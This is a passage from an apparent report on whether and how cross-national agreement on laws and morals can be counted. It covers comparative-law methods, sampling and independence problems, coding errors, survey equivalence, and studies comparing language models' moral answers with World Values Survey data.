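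Jackson also said that in countries where judges develop the law by interpreting it, lawyers, unlike social scientists, describe the law partly to move it towards what they think it should be. She regards this as a legitimate part of legal argument. But it gives readers reason to be cautious when a judge or advocate describes an international "trend", because the description may be intended to help create one.

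In *On What Matters in Comparative Constitutional Law*, Katharine Young of Boston College argues for more attention to law itself. She maintains that a study of a single country can give a foreign reader comparative insight, even if its author compares nothing. She also thinks that Hirschl defined "comparative" with great care but "constitutional" with much less. A constitution can mean just the document, or it can include the practices and institutions that make the document work. Two researchers with the same list of countries could therefore disagree about how many protect a right.

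The German scholar Armin von Bogdandy went furthest. In *Comparative Constitutional Law as a Social Science?*, he rejects the idea that explaining causes is the highest aim of comparison, and defends the older work of interpreting what laws mean to the people who live under them. He accepts that causes can sometimes be found. When Czechoslovakia split, only Slovakia put judges in charge of running the courts. The scholar David Kosař could trace later differences between the two otherwise similar judiciaries to that choice, but such closely matched pairs are rare.

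Von Bogdandy's most damaging observation is that Hirschl considered only texts in English from prestigious publishers, even though he criticized the dominance of the rich West in the field and drew examples from Egypt, Kuwait, Malaysia and Uganda. Hirschl's suggested list of important rulings also left out Italy, Spain and Hungary, where constitutional courts have been very active. A researcher can thus choose countries from every continent and still rely on what one language community has written about them. This supports Hirschl's complaint about narrow samples, but the complaint also applies to his own work.

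### Two official tests for agreement

Some rules of law depend on whether countries agree, so some lawyers have to decide whether they do. Under its statute, the International Court of Justice may apply "general principles of law recognized by civilized nations", a phrase that dates from 1920. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, has been drafting conclusions on how to identify such principles. It adopted eleven on first reading in 2023 and began the second reading in 2025, during which it can still change them.

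The 2023 text replaces "civilized nations" with "the community of nations". To show that a principle is common to the world's legal systems, a lawyer must compare national laws and court decisions, and the comparison must be "wide and representative, including the different regions of the world". The lawyer must then show that the principle is compatible with the international legal system, because a rule that works between neighbours or business partners may not work between states.

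This is a clear improvement on consulting only the usual countries, but the draft sets no minimum number of countries and no share that must agree. It also gives no method for weighing a region in which forty countries have similar laws against one in which ten countries have very different ones.

An earlier case shows how practical limits shape even a careful survey. Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, admitted helping to shoot unarmed prisoners after the fall of Srebrenica in 1995. He said his commanders would have killed him if he had refused. In 1997 the appeal judges of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had to decide whether such a threat is a complete defence to killing innocent people. Judges Gabrielle McDonald and Lal Chand Vohrah surveyed more than two dozen national legal systems, and said they had used those whose law was accessible to them.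 Civil-law countries generally allowed the defence for any crime, while common-law countries generally refused it for murder. The two judges concluded that no general principle covered the point. The limits of their survey matter less because it found disagreement. If all the accessible systems had agreed, the inaccessible ones could still have changed the result.

The European Court of Human Rights has an easier task because a treaty determines which countries count. When the European Convention on Human Rights is unclear, the court often asks whether its member states have reached a consensus. The wider the agreement, the less freedom the court usually gives a state that differs. Von Bogdandy objects to calling this court "foreign" to its members because their own parliaments accepted the treaty. Their acceptance gives the court a justification for relying on consensus that an American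 judge citing the same countries lacks.

*A, B and C v. Ireland* (2010) shows the test's uses and limits. Three women living in Ireland had travelled to England for abortions because Irish law allowed the procedure only when the woman's life was at real risk. The court found that, of its 47 member states, about 30 allowed abortion on request within certain limits, about 40 allowed it on grounds of the woman's health, and only three had stricter rules than Ireland. The judges accepted that a substantial majority allowed abortion on wider grounds than Ireland did.

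Ireland nevertheless won on the main point by 11 votes to 6. The majority reasoned that Ireland had wide freedom to decide because the rights of the woman and the fetus are linked and European states had reached no consensus on when life begins. (The court ruled unanimously for the third woman, who feared that pregnancy would bring back her cancer, because Ireland had given her no workable way to find out whether she qualified for a legal abortion.) The six dissenters replied that the case was about how states balance the two sets of rights, and that Europe had a clear consensus on that question.

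The majority and the dissenters used the same countries and the same laws. The court had no sampling problem, but its judges still disagreed about whether the agreement they had found was on the right question.

### When many countries share one decision

The survey in Erdemović's case included India, Malaysia and Nigeria among the common-law countries, and all three took much of their criminal law from Britain. Their refusal to excuse murder under threat is therefore weak evidence that they and England each considered the question separately and came to the same answer.

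Anthropologists have known about this difficulty since 1888, when Edward Tylor presented a study of marriage customs among some 350 peoples. Francis Galton asked him how many of them had developed their customs independently and how many had copied a common source. Scholars still call this Galton's problem.

Lack of independence weakens the evidence on both sides of *Lawrence v. Texas*, the US Supreme Court case on sodomy laws. Justice Scalia pointed to the many countries that still had such laws. In *This Alien Legacy* (2008), Human Rights Watch found more than 80 countries that punished consensual sex between men, and traced the laws of more than half of them to British colonial rule. British officials had put a ban into the Indian Penal Code of 1860 and carried versions of it to other colonies in Asia and Africa. Justice Kennedy's evidence that 45 European countries accepted the opposite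 view was no more independent, because he was counting the countries bound by a single court ruling.

The same is true of part of the death penalty count. From the mid-1990s, the Council of Europe required countries wanting to join to give up executions. Several eastern European states on Amnesty International's list of 113 abolitionist countries changed their law while meeting that condition.

Judges also borrow from one another when no empire or treaty pressures them to. Hirschl describes an international community of jurists who read each other's rulings, and the spread of proportionality, a shared method for weighing competing rights and interests. When scholars find that many courts reason alike, this borrowing may be the reason.

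If 113 countries have abolished the death penalty, that count is correct whatever their reasons. Copying matters when someone uses the count as evidence for a further claim, such as that abolition is right or that it comes naturally to human societies.

The legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein worked out when such an inference is sound in *The Law of Other States* (2006). They relied on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that each member of a group has the same chance *p* of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and that they answer independently. For an odd number of members *n*, the chance that the majority is right is

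P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n. If *p* is above one half, P rises towards 1 as the group grows.

Posner and Sunstein apply this to states, under three conditions. The states' laws must reflect a real judgment on the question, so laws imposed by a dictator or a lobby don't count. The states must be similar enough for the same answer to be right for all of them. And each state must have judged independently.

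The third condition makes a large difference. If 101 independent states each have a 55 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 84 percent of the time. If the same states form five blocs of roughly equal size, each following a single leader, the majority is right only about 59 percent of the time. If one bloc contains more than half of the states, the figure falls to 55 percent.

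Most real cases lie between full independence and outright copying. If every pair of *n* states has a correlation of ρ between their answers, the average answer is only as precise as the average from n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent states. For 101 states with a modest correlation of 0.2, this is about 4.8 independent states, even though no state simply copies another.

Under Condorcet's theorem, a majority can also be less reliable than its individual members. If each of 101 independent states has a 45 percent chance of being right, the majority is right only 16 percent of the time. A defender of slavery in 1750 could have cited the laws of many states. The theorem cannot be used to determine whether states are more likely to be right or wrong, which is most of what people want to know about a disputed moral question. Some philosophers would add that moral questions have no correct answers.

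A country can later decide for itself about a law it inherited. India's Supreme Court struck down the colonial ban on gay sex in 2018, and Singapore's parliament repealed its version in 2022, while Uganda passed a much harsher law in 2023. Because each of these countries has considered the question for itself, its present law is better evidence of what it holds than a clause that no legislature has looked at since independence, and a careful count would give it more weight.

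### Sixty societies and ten

Two well-known studies of morals across cultures handled these two problems very differently. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), by Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse, tested whether people everywhere approve of seven kinds of cooperation: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting others' property. It used a sample of 60 societies from the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographic writing. The archive's staff had divided the world into 60 cultural areas and chosen one well-documented society from each, partly to address Galton's problem.

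The team searched more than 600 sources for passages that described one of the seven behaviours, and recorded whether people regarded it as good or bad. Of the 962 judgments they found, 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft as a show of dominance. Most of the seven values appeared in most of the societies, and about equally often in every region.

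This is some of the best evidence that any moral views are close to universal. The sample spans the world and limits double counting, and the researchers stated in advance what results would count against their hypothesis. But many societies' records do not mention all seven values, and a missing value could mean that the people lacked it or only that no visitor wrote about it. The seven values are also very general. Knowing that people everywhere admire loyalty to relatives and fairness in dividing goods is not enough to predict what they expect of an official who could give a cousin a job.

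H. Clark Barrett and colleagues tested a more specific rule, that deliberate harm is much worse than accidental harm, in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment* (2016). The rule holds in Western law and psychology, and many scholars had assumed that all people accept it. The team asked 322 people in ten societies to judge stories about wrongdoing. Eight of the societies were small-scale, among them the Hadza of Tanzania, the Tsimane of Bolivia and the people of Yasawa, an island in Fiji. The other two were Los Angeles and a village in Ukraine. In the stories, a character took someone's property, hit someone, poisoned a water supply or broke a food taboo, in some versions on purpose and in others by accident.

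People in all ten societies took intentions or circumstances into account, but to very different degrees. Intent made the largest difference in Los Angeles and the Ukrainian village, and very little difference on Yasawa. Psychologists who had tested only Americans and Europeans would have found a strong, consistent effect and had no reason to doubt that it was universal.

The study sampled about 32 people per society, too few to give precise figures for any one of them, and ten societies are too few to establish what most of the world thinks. But the study needs only a few clear exceptions to refute a claim about everyone. Curry's team had the harder task, because evidence for a universal rule has to come from a sample in which exceptions had a fair chance to appear.

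The two results are compatible, because people nearly everywhere can agree that harming a member of one's own group is bad and still disagree about how bad it is to do so by mistake.

### The sample behind a model's answer

When a language model answers from memory, its implicit sample of societies is its training text, which covers some societies far more than others. In constitutional law, the societies covered most are probably Hirschl's dozen democracies. Jackson notes that English has become a common language even for law, and links this to the Western focus that Hirschl criticized. A model trained mostly on English text also has the limitation that von Bogdandy found in Hirschl's book, because much of the model's information about Kuwait or Uganda will come from English-language writers.

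A made-up example shows how far this could distort a count. Suppose that 12 of 199 countries account for 80 percent of everything written about a legal question, that 10 of those 12 have a certain rule, and that 50 of the other 187 have it. Then 60 of the 199 countries, or 30 percent, have the rule. Weighting each country by the amount of text about it raises the figure to 72 percent. A model that mistook the weighted figure for the share of countries would wrongly report that most countries have the rule.

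Real models are not this simple, and later tests in this report measure how their accuracy varies by region. Their training text also includes counts that other people have made. For example, a model can correctly report that a minority of countries allow same-sex marriage, even if it has read a lot about the countries that do, because many writers have stated the total.

A thousand web pages that repeat one figure from one advocacy group are a single piece of evidence, just as forty states that inherited the same penal code reflect a single decision. A model cannot reliably tell those pages from ones that report a thousand separate counts.

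Better information is often available. In 1667 the philosopher Leibniz imagined a collection of the laws of all peoples at all times, and Hirschl thought the internet had more or less provided one for constitutional law. A chatbot that can search the web could count from such a collection. If a chatbot answered without searching, asking it which countries its answer was based on is less useful, because it will write a plausible list whether or not those countries influenced the answer.

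## Whether different societies' rules can be counted as the same rule

Someone with a complete list of countries still has to decide which of their laws amount to the same rule. A lawyer who insists on identical wording will find almost no agreement, because two laws seldom share it, and one who accepts any resemblance will find agreement everywhere. To avoid both results, most comparative lawyers start from a practical problem instead of a legal term.

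### The will that came too late

In 1986 an Englishman, Arthur Barratt, cut his two daughters out of his will after a quarrel. They made up, and in July he asked his solicitors for a new will leaving each daughter £9,000. The solicitors delayed, and he died in September with the old will still in force. Could the daughters make the solicitors compensate them for the lost inheritance?

In *White v Jones* (1995) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held by three votes to two that two daughters could claim compensation for an inheritance they had lost through the carelessness of their father's lawyers. The daughters had no contract with the firm, so they won in tort, the branch of law that deals with wrongs between people whether or not they have a contract. A German daughter in much the same position had won her case in 1965 because the judges held that her father's contract with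 his lawyer also protected her. German tort law generally gives no compensation for purely financial losses caused by carelessness. A researcher looking for countries where lawyers are liable in tort to disappointed heirs would therefore list England and leave out Germany, even though the daughters won in both countries.

Searching under "contract" produces a different mistake. Both fathers had a contract with a lawyer. The German daughter's claim came from her father's contract, but the English daughters could not sue on their father's because English law at the time let only the parties to a contract do so.

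| Question | England | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Is the lawyer liable to the heir in tort? | Yes | No |
| Can the heir sue under the client's contract? | No | Yes |
| Can the heir make the lawyer pay? | Yes | Yes |

Comparative lawyers call the approach behind the last row the functional method. The researcher first describes the problem without using any legal system's terms: a client asks a lawyer to make sure that some property goes to a certain person, the lawyer carelessly fails to do so, the client dies, and the person gets nothing. The researcher then finds out what each country does about this, whether through tort, contract, an insurance fund, a judge's power to correct wills, or nothing. The researcher compares the solutions only after this. Different rules that deal with the same problem are called functional equivalents.

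The choice of label can also change which countries look alike. *Formal Versus Functional Method in Comparative Constitutional Law* (Bignami, 2016) compares how courts in Germany, France and the United States review government policy on matters such as the environment, consumer protection and social insurance. German judges do this mainly under the constitution, while French and American judges do it mostly under administrative law, the ordinary law that governs public bodies. Someone who reads only books on constitutional law would therefore find plenty of review in Germany and little in the other two. These labels group France with the United States, but Bignami found that France resembles Germany more closely in what its judges actually enforce. American judges mostly check whether officials followed a rational procedure, while French judges apply general principles of law.

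She does not recommend the functional method for every purpose. A philosopher who thinks a constitution expresses a nation's identity has good reason to study the text itself, and a judge interpreting a clause may only want to know how foreign judges have read a similar one.

### Presuming that results are similar

The best-known statement of the method is in *An Introduction to Comparative Law*, a textbook by the German scholars Konrad Zweigert and Hein Kötz. They held that every society's legal system faces essentially the same problems and solves them by different means, though "very often with similar results". They advised researchers to presume that practical results are similar. A researcher who finds a large difference should check whether the question was free of local legal terms and whether the search covered enough of the foreign law.

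Rechecking apparent differences is good advice for a beginner who has looked up "tort" in a German book and found nothing about wills. But it biases a count towards agreement, because the researcher doesn't recheck the similarities too. Suppose that 120 of 200 countries have a rule, and that a researcher misclassifies one in ten of the countries that have it and one in ten of those that don't. The first count is 116, since the researcher misses 12 countries that have the rule and wrongly includes 8 that don't. If the researcher then rechecks only the countries that seemed to lack the rule, and corrects every mistake there, the count rises to 128, which is further from the true total of 120 despite the extra checking.

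Zweigert and Kötz also limited the presumption to the relatively unpolitical parts of private law, such as commercial contracts. They set aside subjects on which people have strong moral views, mainly in family law and inheritance. Anyone who uses the presumption to claim that most societies agree about divorce or euthanasia is extending it beyond the subjects to which they applied it.

### What the functional method leaves out

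In *Critical Comparisons*, Frankenberg (1985) attacked the idea that a comparative lawyer can view all legal systems from a neutral position. The lawyer who defines "the problem" tends to choose one that their own legal system already recognises. Foreign law then appears as a set of better or worse answers to a question that people abroad may never have asked. *Guidebook to a Foreign Land* explains that Frankenberg was mainly criticising the kind of functionalism that suppresses differences.

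Pierre Legrand, who teaches comparative law at the Sorbonne, goes further. He has argued in many articles that a rule has no meaning apart from the culture of the people who use it, so a lawyer who reduces it to a result loses most of what there was to understand. He wants comparatists to presume difference instead of similarity. *Comparative Law's Shallows and Hollows* (2025) is his furious review of a short introduction to the subject, which he wants teachers to keep away from students. In the review, he presents his own convictions as interpretations and not as objective truth. That is consistent with his argument, but it means that presuming difference is no more neutral a starting point than presuming similarity.

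Divorce illustrates these critics' concern. Michaels, in *The Functional Method of Comparative Law*, reports that Western courts have become more willing to recognise Islamic divorces in which the husband simply repudiates his wife. The reasoning is that Western divorce nominally requires consent or a court's decision, but in practice one spouse can usually end the marriage against the other's will, so the two kinds of divorce serve the same function. But under the traditional Islamic rules, a wife who wants to leave cannot repudiate her husband in the same way and needs his agreement or a judge. A claim that most countries let one spouse end a marriage alone would count both kinds of law and hide this difference, which many people regard as the main moral issue.

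Michaels defends a more modest version of functionalism. He thinks scholars have used several ideas of "function" without distinguishing them, and that the soundest is equivalence, meaning that two institutions are comparable because they respond to the same problem, even if they differ in every other respect. On this account, calling repudiation and Western divorce equivalent means only that both end marriages. A researcher must still study the culture around each to find out what else it does. Michaels also answers the critics' appeal to culture by pointing out that people sometimes invent traditions or defend bad ones, and that an outsider who knows how other societies handle the same problem is better placed to criticise such traditions.

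This modest version cannot show which law is better, because laws that are equivalent for one purpose are by definition equally good for that purpose. Michaels compares accident law in England, where an injured person sues the careless driver, with New Zealand's, where a public insurance scheme pays. New Zealand's law is arguably better at compensating people because the scheme costs less to run, and England's is arguably better at making drivers careful. New Zealand can use criminal penalties to deter bad driving, but these have drawbacks too, and soon the researcher is comparing the two legal systems as a whole.

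A rule does not gain moral authority just because most countries, or even all of them, share it. The French jurist Raymond Saleilles proposed treating the solution that most legal systems adopt as a kind of ideal law, but Michaels asks why being common should make a rule better.

He also concedes some of the critics' other points. Showing that many societies pursue the same goal can lead people to think the goal is necessary when it is only widespread. Functional comparison also treats each legal system as a separate whole, so it deals poorly with disagreements within a country and influences between countries. But he doubts that any other method of comparative law does better.

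Many comparative lawyers still disagree about functionalism. Brand thinks in *Conceptual Comparisons* that it stays dominant only for lack of alternatives, and Stephenson's *'Difference' and 'Similarity' in Comparative Law* (2025) describes growing criticism of it. Max-EuP's *Comparative Law* (2012) describes a compromise, which is to record both the equivalent result and the particular cultural way in which each system reaches it.

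Someone counting countries can still use the functional method to decide what to put in each row of the table, provided that each row covers a narrow question. They could check whether forty countries make the careless lawyer pay the heir, but even if so, it would not follow that those countries have the same view of a lawyer's duties.

### Forty-six countries, coded twice

To compare laws across many countries, researchers turn each country's law into a number, a process called coding. In 1998 the economists Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny published an index of shareholder rights in 49 countries. They gave a country one point for each of six rules it had, such as letting shareholders vote by mail or letting the owners of a tenth of the shares or less call a special meeting. Common-law countries scored higher than civil-law countries, and countries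 with higher scores had larger stock markets. More than a hundred published papers later used the index.

Spamann (2008), in *'Law and Finance' Revisited*, collected the law again for 46 of the countries, leaving out Indonesia, Sri Lanka and Zimbabwe because he found no suitable lawyer to help with them. The original team had worked without lawyers, mostly from secondary sources such as accountants' guides to doing business abroad. Spamann sent questionnaires to leading local lawyers, often with many rounds of follow-up questions, and checked their answers against the statutes, cases and legal commentaries. He also wrote a 15-page protocol for coding doubtful cases.

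He had to correct 33 of the 46 scores. The correlation between the old and the corrected scores was only 0.53, so either set accounts for about 28 percent (0.53²) of the variation in the other. The United States fell from 5, the highest score in the sample, to 2, the lowest. The advantage of common-law countries and the link with the size of stock markets both disappeared. The published version, *The "Antidirector Rights Index" Revisited* (2010), has the same number of corrections and correlation.

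Many of the errors came from vague definitions. Austria and Germany have almost identical provisions giving existing shareholders the first chance to buy new shares, with some exceptions, but the original team gave the point only to Austria. In both Finland and the United States, a voting system that helps minority shareholders win board seats applies only if a company adopts it, but only the United States got the point. Either score could be defended in each case, but not different scores for the same rule.

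Other scores didn't fit any sensible reading of the definition. A country earned one of the six points if shareholders who objected to a fundamental change, such as a merger, had the right to go to court or to make the company buy their shares. The original index credited 24 of the 46 countries with this right, while Spamann found it in 44, all but Mexico and Pakistan. "Most countries have this rule" is true on either count, but 52 percent is a bare majority and 96 percent is close to unanimity.

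In reaching the figure of 44, Spamann counted the right wherever it existed, but he stressed that its effectiveness varies greatly, since one country may favour the person suing on costs and another on how strictly judges examine the decision. His choices can also be disputed, but he tried every plausible reading of the definitions and found large deviations from the original index under all of them. Three of the original economists and a colleague published a revised index after seeing an early draft of his work, and common-law countries still score higher on it. Spamann replied that they had changed what the index measured, in ways that were hard to justify or too vague to replicate.

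Spamann also found it odd that the local experts in an earlier survey had pointed out only eight errors. The economists Marco Pagano and Paolo Volpin had sent them the original scores and asked whether these had since changed. Spamann's explanation is that each expert, seeing a score already filled in, read the vague definition in whatever way made the score correct. This is a reason to ask an expert (or a chatbot) an open question instead of asking them to confirm an answer.

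### Rights on paper

Article 35 of China's constitution promises citizens freedom of speech, the press, assembly and demonstration, so a researcher counting constitutions that protect free speech would have to include China's. But according to I-CONnect's *Constitutional Text and Political Reality in China*, the legal scholar Zhang calls the constitution a façade, because it contains no meaningful way to enforce its promises and officials break them daily.

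David Law and Mila Versteeg's *Sham Constitutions* (2013) measures such gaps around the world. It compares the rights each country's constitution promised with ratings of how well the government respected those rights. By this measure, a constitution is a sham if it promises much and the government delivers little. A government that promises little and keeps to it scores better than one that promises everything, even if their citizens are equally free, so the scores should not be read as a ranking of freedom. They also depend on the people who rate governments, who have to decide, for example, how many arrests of journalists amount to a violation.

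Later work suggests that the gap varies from right to right. Versteeg and Adam Chilton found in *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020) that governments respect a constitutional right more reliably when organisations such as trade unions, churches or political parties have an interest in defending it. Constitutional bans on torture, which protect individuals who often have no organisation behind them, made little difference. If that is right, a count of constitutions is better evidence about freedom of religion than about torture.

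A constitution is also poor evidence of what citizens think. Versteeg finds in *Unpopular Constitutionalism* that constitutional rights are often disconnected from popular values, and she attributes this to a dilemma for drafters. Expressing the nation's own traditions may flout international human rights norms, but copying those norms may produce a text that is remote from what people believe and fails in practice. She concludes that most drafters have copied the norms. An equality clause shared by two constitutions may therefore be better evidence of which models their drafters consulted than of opinion in either country.

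### Whether a survey question means the same everywhere

Surveys avoid the gap between law and opinion by asking people directly, but they still face the problem of equivalence, because people may understand the same question differently. Some may take "justifiable", the World Values Survey's word, to mean "morally right", and others "forgivable in the circumstances". Someone who thinks a hungry parent who steals bread does wrong but deserves forgiveness would give different answers under the two readings. If the usual translation of "justifiable" is closer to the first meaning in one language and to the second in another, two countries with the same views on theft will seem to disagree.

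"Fair" is even harder to translate. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka argues that it expresses a distinctively English idea with no exact counterpart in most languages. German speakers borrowed the word. French translators must choose between words such as *juste*, which can also mean "just" or "correct", and *équitable*. A finding that people in fifty countries value "fairness" may therefore combine answers about equal shares, about following the rules of the game and about giving people what they deserve.

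Researchers say that a question has measurement equivalence if people with the same attitude give the same answers regardless of the group they belong to. A common way to test this is to model each answer in a set of related questions as

answer = τ + λ × attitude + error

where λ is how strongly the answer responds to the attitude, and τ is the answer that someone whose attitude is zero would give. If λ is equal across countries, researchers can compare how attitudes vary within each one, for example whether older people are stricter. To compare national averages they also need τ to be equal. Suppose that the true average attitude to divorce is 4 in two countries and that λ is 1 in both, but that τ is 0 in the first and 2 in the second, because of a softer translation or a habit of avoiding low numbers. The averages will be 4 and 6, on opposite sides of the middle of a scale from 1 to 10.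 Anyone counting countries that lean towards accepting divorce would count one and not the other.

Gary King and colleagues (2004) asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese reported more say than the Mexicans, although Mexican voters had recently removed a party that had governed for 71 years. The researchers also asked everyone to rate, on the same scale, imaginary people described in a few sentences. Chinese respondents gave these imaginary people higher ratings than Mexican respondents did, so they were evidently using a lower standard for having a say. Once the researchers adjusted for this, Mexico ranked above China.

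Few surveys of moral opinion include such checks, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. José Alemán and Dwayne Woods (2016) tested whether two broad measures of values from the World Values Survey were comparable between countries, and found that they mostly were not. Christian Welzel and Ronald Inglehart, who had developed these measures, replied that such tests are too strict, and that a national average is meaningful if it predicts other facts about a country, such as how democratic it is. Their reply is reasonable for an average over many questions, where differences in translation can partly cancel out, but less so for a claim that depends on one word in one question.

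### Which killings are murder

Nearly everyone agrees that murder is wrong, partly because "murder" means a wrongful killing. People can agree on this and still disagree about which killings are wrong, just as two people can agree that nobody should pay too much for a house but disagree about what price is too high.

If a doctor in England gives a dying patient a lethal injection at the patient's request, the doctor commits murder, which carries a mandatory life sentence. In Germany the same act is a separate and much lesser crime, killing on request, with a maximum sentence of five years. In the Netherlands it is lawful if the doctor meets certain conditions and reports the death. All three countries punish murder severely, and a count based on that fact would treat them as having the same rule.

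Even the usual translation of a legal term is unreliable. German law reserves the word *Mord* for killings with an especially bad feature such as greed or treachery, and classes most other intentional killings as *Totschlag*, which English writers often translate as "manslaughter". Many killings that an English court would call murder are *Totschlag* in Germany, so someone comparing murder rates or sentences by name would be comparing different sets of killings.

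Agreement at this level of abstraction still rules out a society that allows its members to kill each other whenever they like, and ethnographers have not found one. But people usually ask about a consensus because they have a specific case in mind. Someone who wonders whether euthanasia is acceptable learns nothing from hearing that all societies condemn murder, and could easily be misled by it.

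### One English sentence for several laws

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how the world's legal systems treat euthanasia, and it replies, "Most legal systems regard the intentional killing of a patient as a serious crime, though some allow exceptions." This is accurate, but "a serious crime" covers both England's mandatory life sentence and Germany's five-year maximum, and a reader would not guess that the two countries' laws differ.

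Any short summary leaves things out, even a law professor's, but a language model more easily writes a smooth sentence where a person would have got stuck. A lawyer filling in a table of countries' laws has to decide whether Germany's offence of killing on request belongs in the column for murder. A model writing a paragraph can avoid that decision by choosing a word broad enough to cover both, and much of the English text it learned from already translates *Mord* as "murder" without comment. In the same way, it can merge repudiation with no-fault divorce, or a free-speech clause that judges enforce with one that they can't.

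A user following the functional method can ask a better question than whether most countries treat euthanasia as murder. They can describe the doctor, the patient and the injection, and ask what would happen to the doctor in each of ten named countries, under which provision, and how often prosecutors bring such cases. The model may still get some of the ten wrong, but the user can check each answer by looking up that country. A later section reports on benchmarks built from such functional comparisons.

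## Comparisons of models' own moral answers with international surveys

Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot how justifiable divorce is, on the World Values Survey's ten-point scale, and the chatbot answers 8. If people in one country average 7.8 and people in another average 3.1, the chatbot's answer is closer to the first country's average. After dozens of such questions, the researcher can rank the surveyed countries by how closely their answers match the chatbot's. Much of the evidence that language models have Western values comes from comparisons like this.

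The questions don't mention a population, so they measure a model's own answers rather than its estimates of what a population believes. Because a model can answer differently each time, researchers usually ask each question many times and use the average or most frequent answer. Some compare the full distribution of answers instead, because an average can hide disagreement within a country.

### Results from 2023 and 2024

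Durmus and colleagues (2023) built GlobalOpinionQA, one of the first data sets for comparing models' answers with those of people in different countries, from questions in the World Values Survey and Pew's international polls. When they named a country in the prompt, the model's answers still differed from those of the country's people. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) note in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* that the model sometimes justified its answers with stereotypes.

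In "Which Humans?" (2023), Mohammad Atari and colleagues treated GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, as another country. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), they collected 1,000 answers from the model to each question and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The closest matches were Germany, Britain, Australia and New Zealand (MacAndrew, *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*, 2026). The team later repeated the analysis with newer models and with questions in Spanish, and the result barely changed.

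For *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, ten survey questions. They placed the answers on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which scores each country on two scales. The first runs from traditional to secular values, and the second from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, such as tolerance of homosexuality and readiness to sign petitions. On a map of 107 countries, all five models fell near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

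The team then told the models to answer as an average person from a named country. With GPT-4 and its two successors, this brought the answers closer to the actual survey answers for 71 to 81 percent of countries. An answer given under this instruction is no longer the model's own and is closer to an estimate of what people in that country think.

### WEIRD answers and human rights

Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, tested which features of a country predict that a model's answers will resemble those of its people. They put World Values Survey questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Meta's Llama-3, Alibaba's Qwen and BLOOM, an open model trained on text in 46 languages. For each model, they ranked the countries by how closely its answers matched those of their people. They compared this ranking with five others, one for each letter of WEIRD: whether the country is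 Western, its average years of schooling, its industrial strength, its income per person and its political rights. Developers have since replaced nearly all of the models tested.

To compare two rankings they used Kendall's coefficient, which without ties is

τ = (P − Q) / (P + Q)

where P is the number of pairs of countries that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number that they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0.

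A country's political rights best predicted how similar its answers were to a model's, with a coefficient of 0.42 for GPT-3.5 and 0.30 for BLOOM and Qwen. This means that, ignoring ties, GPT-3.5's answers are closer to those of the more democratic of two randomly chosen countries about 71 percent of the time. The figure is about 65 percent for BLOOM and Qwen, so even the least WEIRD models leaned toward more democratic countries. Income and industry were much weaker predictors, with coefficients between 0.11 and 0.18.

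Resembling these countries is not always a fault in a model. GPT-3.5 answered that a man is never justified in beating his wife, as did 91 percent of New Zealanders but only 23 percent of people in Tajikistan. The team therefore also checked the models' answers against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional charters. GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM judged the answers, and an answer counted as a violation if at least two of them labeled it one.

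| Model | Kendall's τ with political rights | Answers violating the Universal Declaration | Answers violating the Southeast Asian (ASEAN) declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.42 | 13.9% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0.40 | 11.9% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3 | 0.38 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| BLOOM | 0.30 | 15.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen | 0.30 | 14.0% | 13.7% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2 to 4 percent more likely to give answers that violate human rights, but this is true only in comparison with GPT-4. GPT-3.5's answers leaned furthest towards democratic countries, yet it had almost the same share of violations as Qwen under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the largest share of any model under the ASEAN Human Rights Declaration.

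The judging was also rough. The team classified 150 answers by hand, and the judges agreed with 91 percent of these classifications, so a difference of two percentage points between models could easily be error. The judges also counted some descriptions as violations. One survey question asks how often elections in "this country" prevent opposition candidates from running. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often", and the judges recorded a violation of political rights, although this answer is not an endorsement of the practice.

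Some violations are clearer, such as Llama-3 and BLOOM agreeing that a man who cannot father children is not a real man. Such answers are a reason not to treat cultural variety as a goal in itself, but the totals don't show that less Western models are generally worse on human rights.

### Newer models, including Chinese ones

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' values come from the country that built them, in which case Chinese models should answer more like Chinese people. The study covered ten Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, and ten American ones, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. The researchers asked each model 20 times how justifiable the World Values Survey's 19 kinds of conduct are, and compared the answers with those of 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents. Because some people rate everything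 as fairly justifiable and others rate nothing so, they rescaled each set of answers to compare only which actions were rated more or less justifiable than the rest.

All the models' answers were closer to those of American respondents than to those of Chinese respondents. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, the gap was about 0.32 for the American models. It was almost as large for the Chinese models, at about 0.29, even though the Chinese government requires developers to build socialist values into their models.

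The team found the same lean on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, but that result is weaker evidence because the questionnaire doesn't distinguish Chinese from American respondents well. The average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's.

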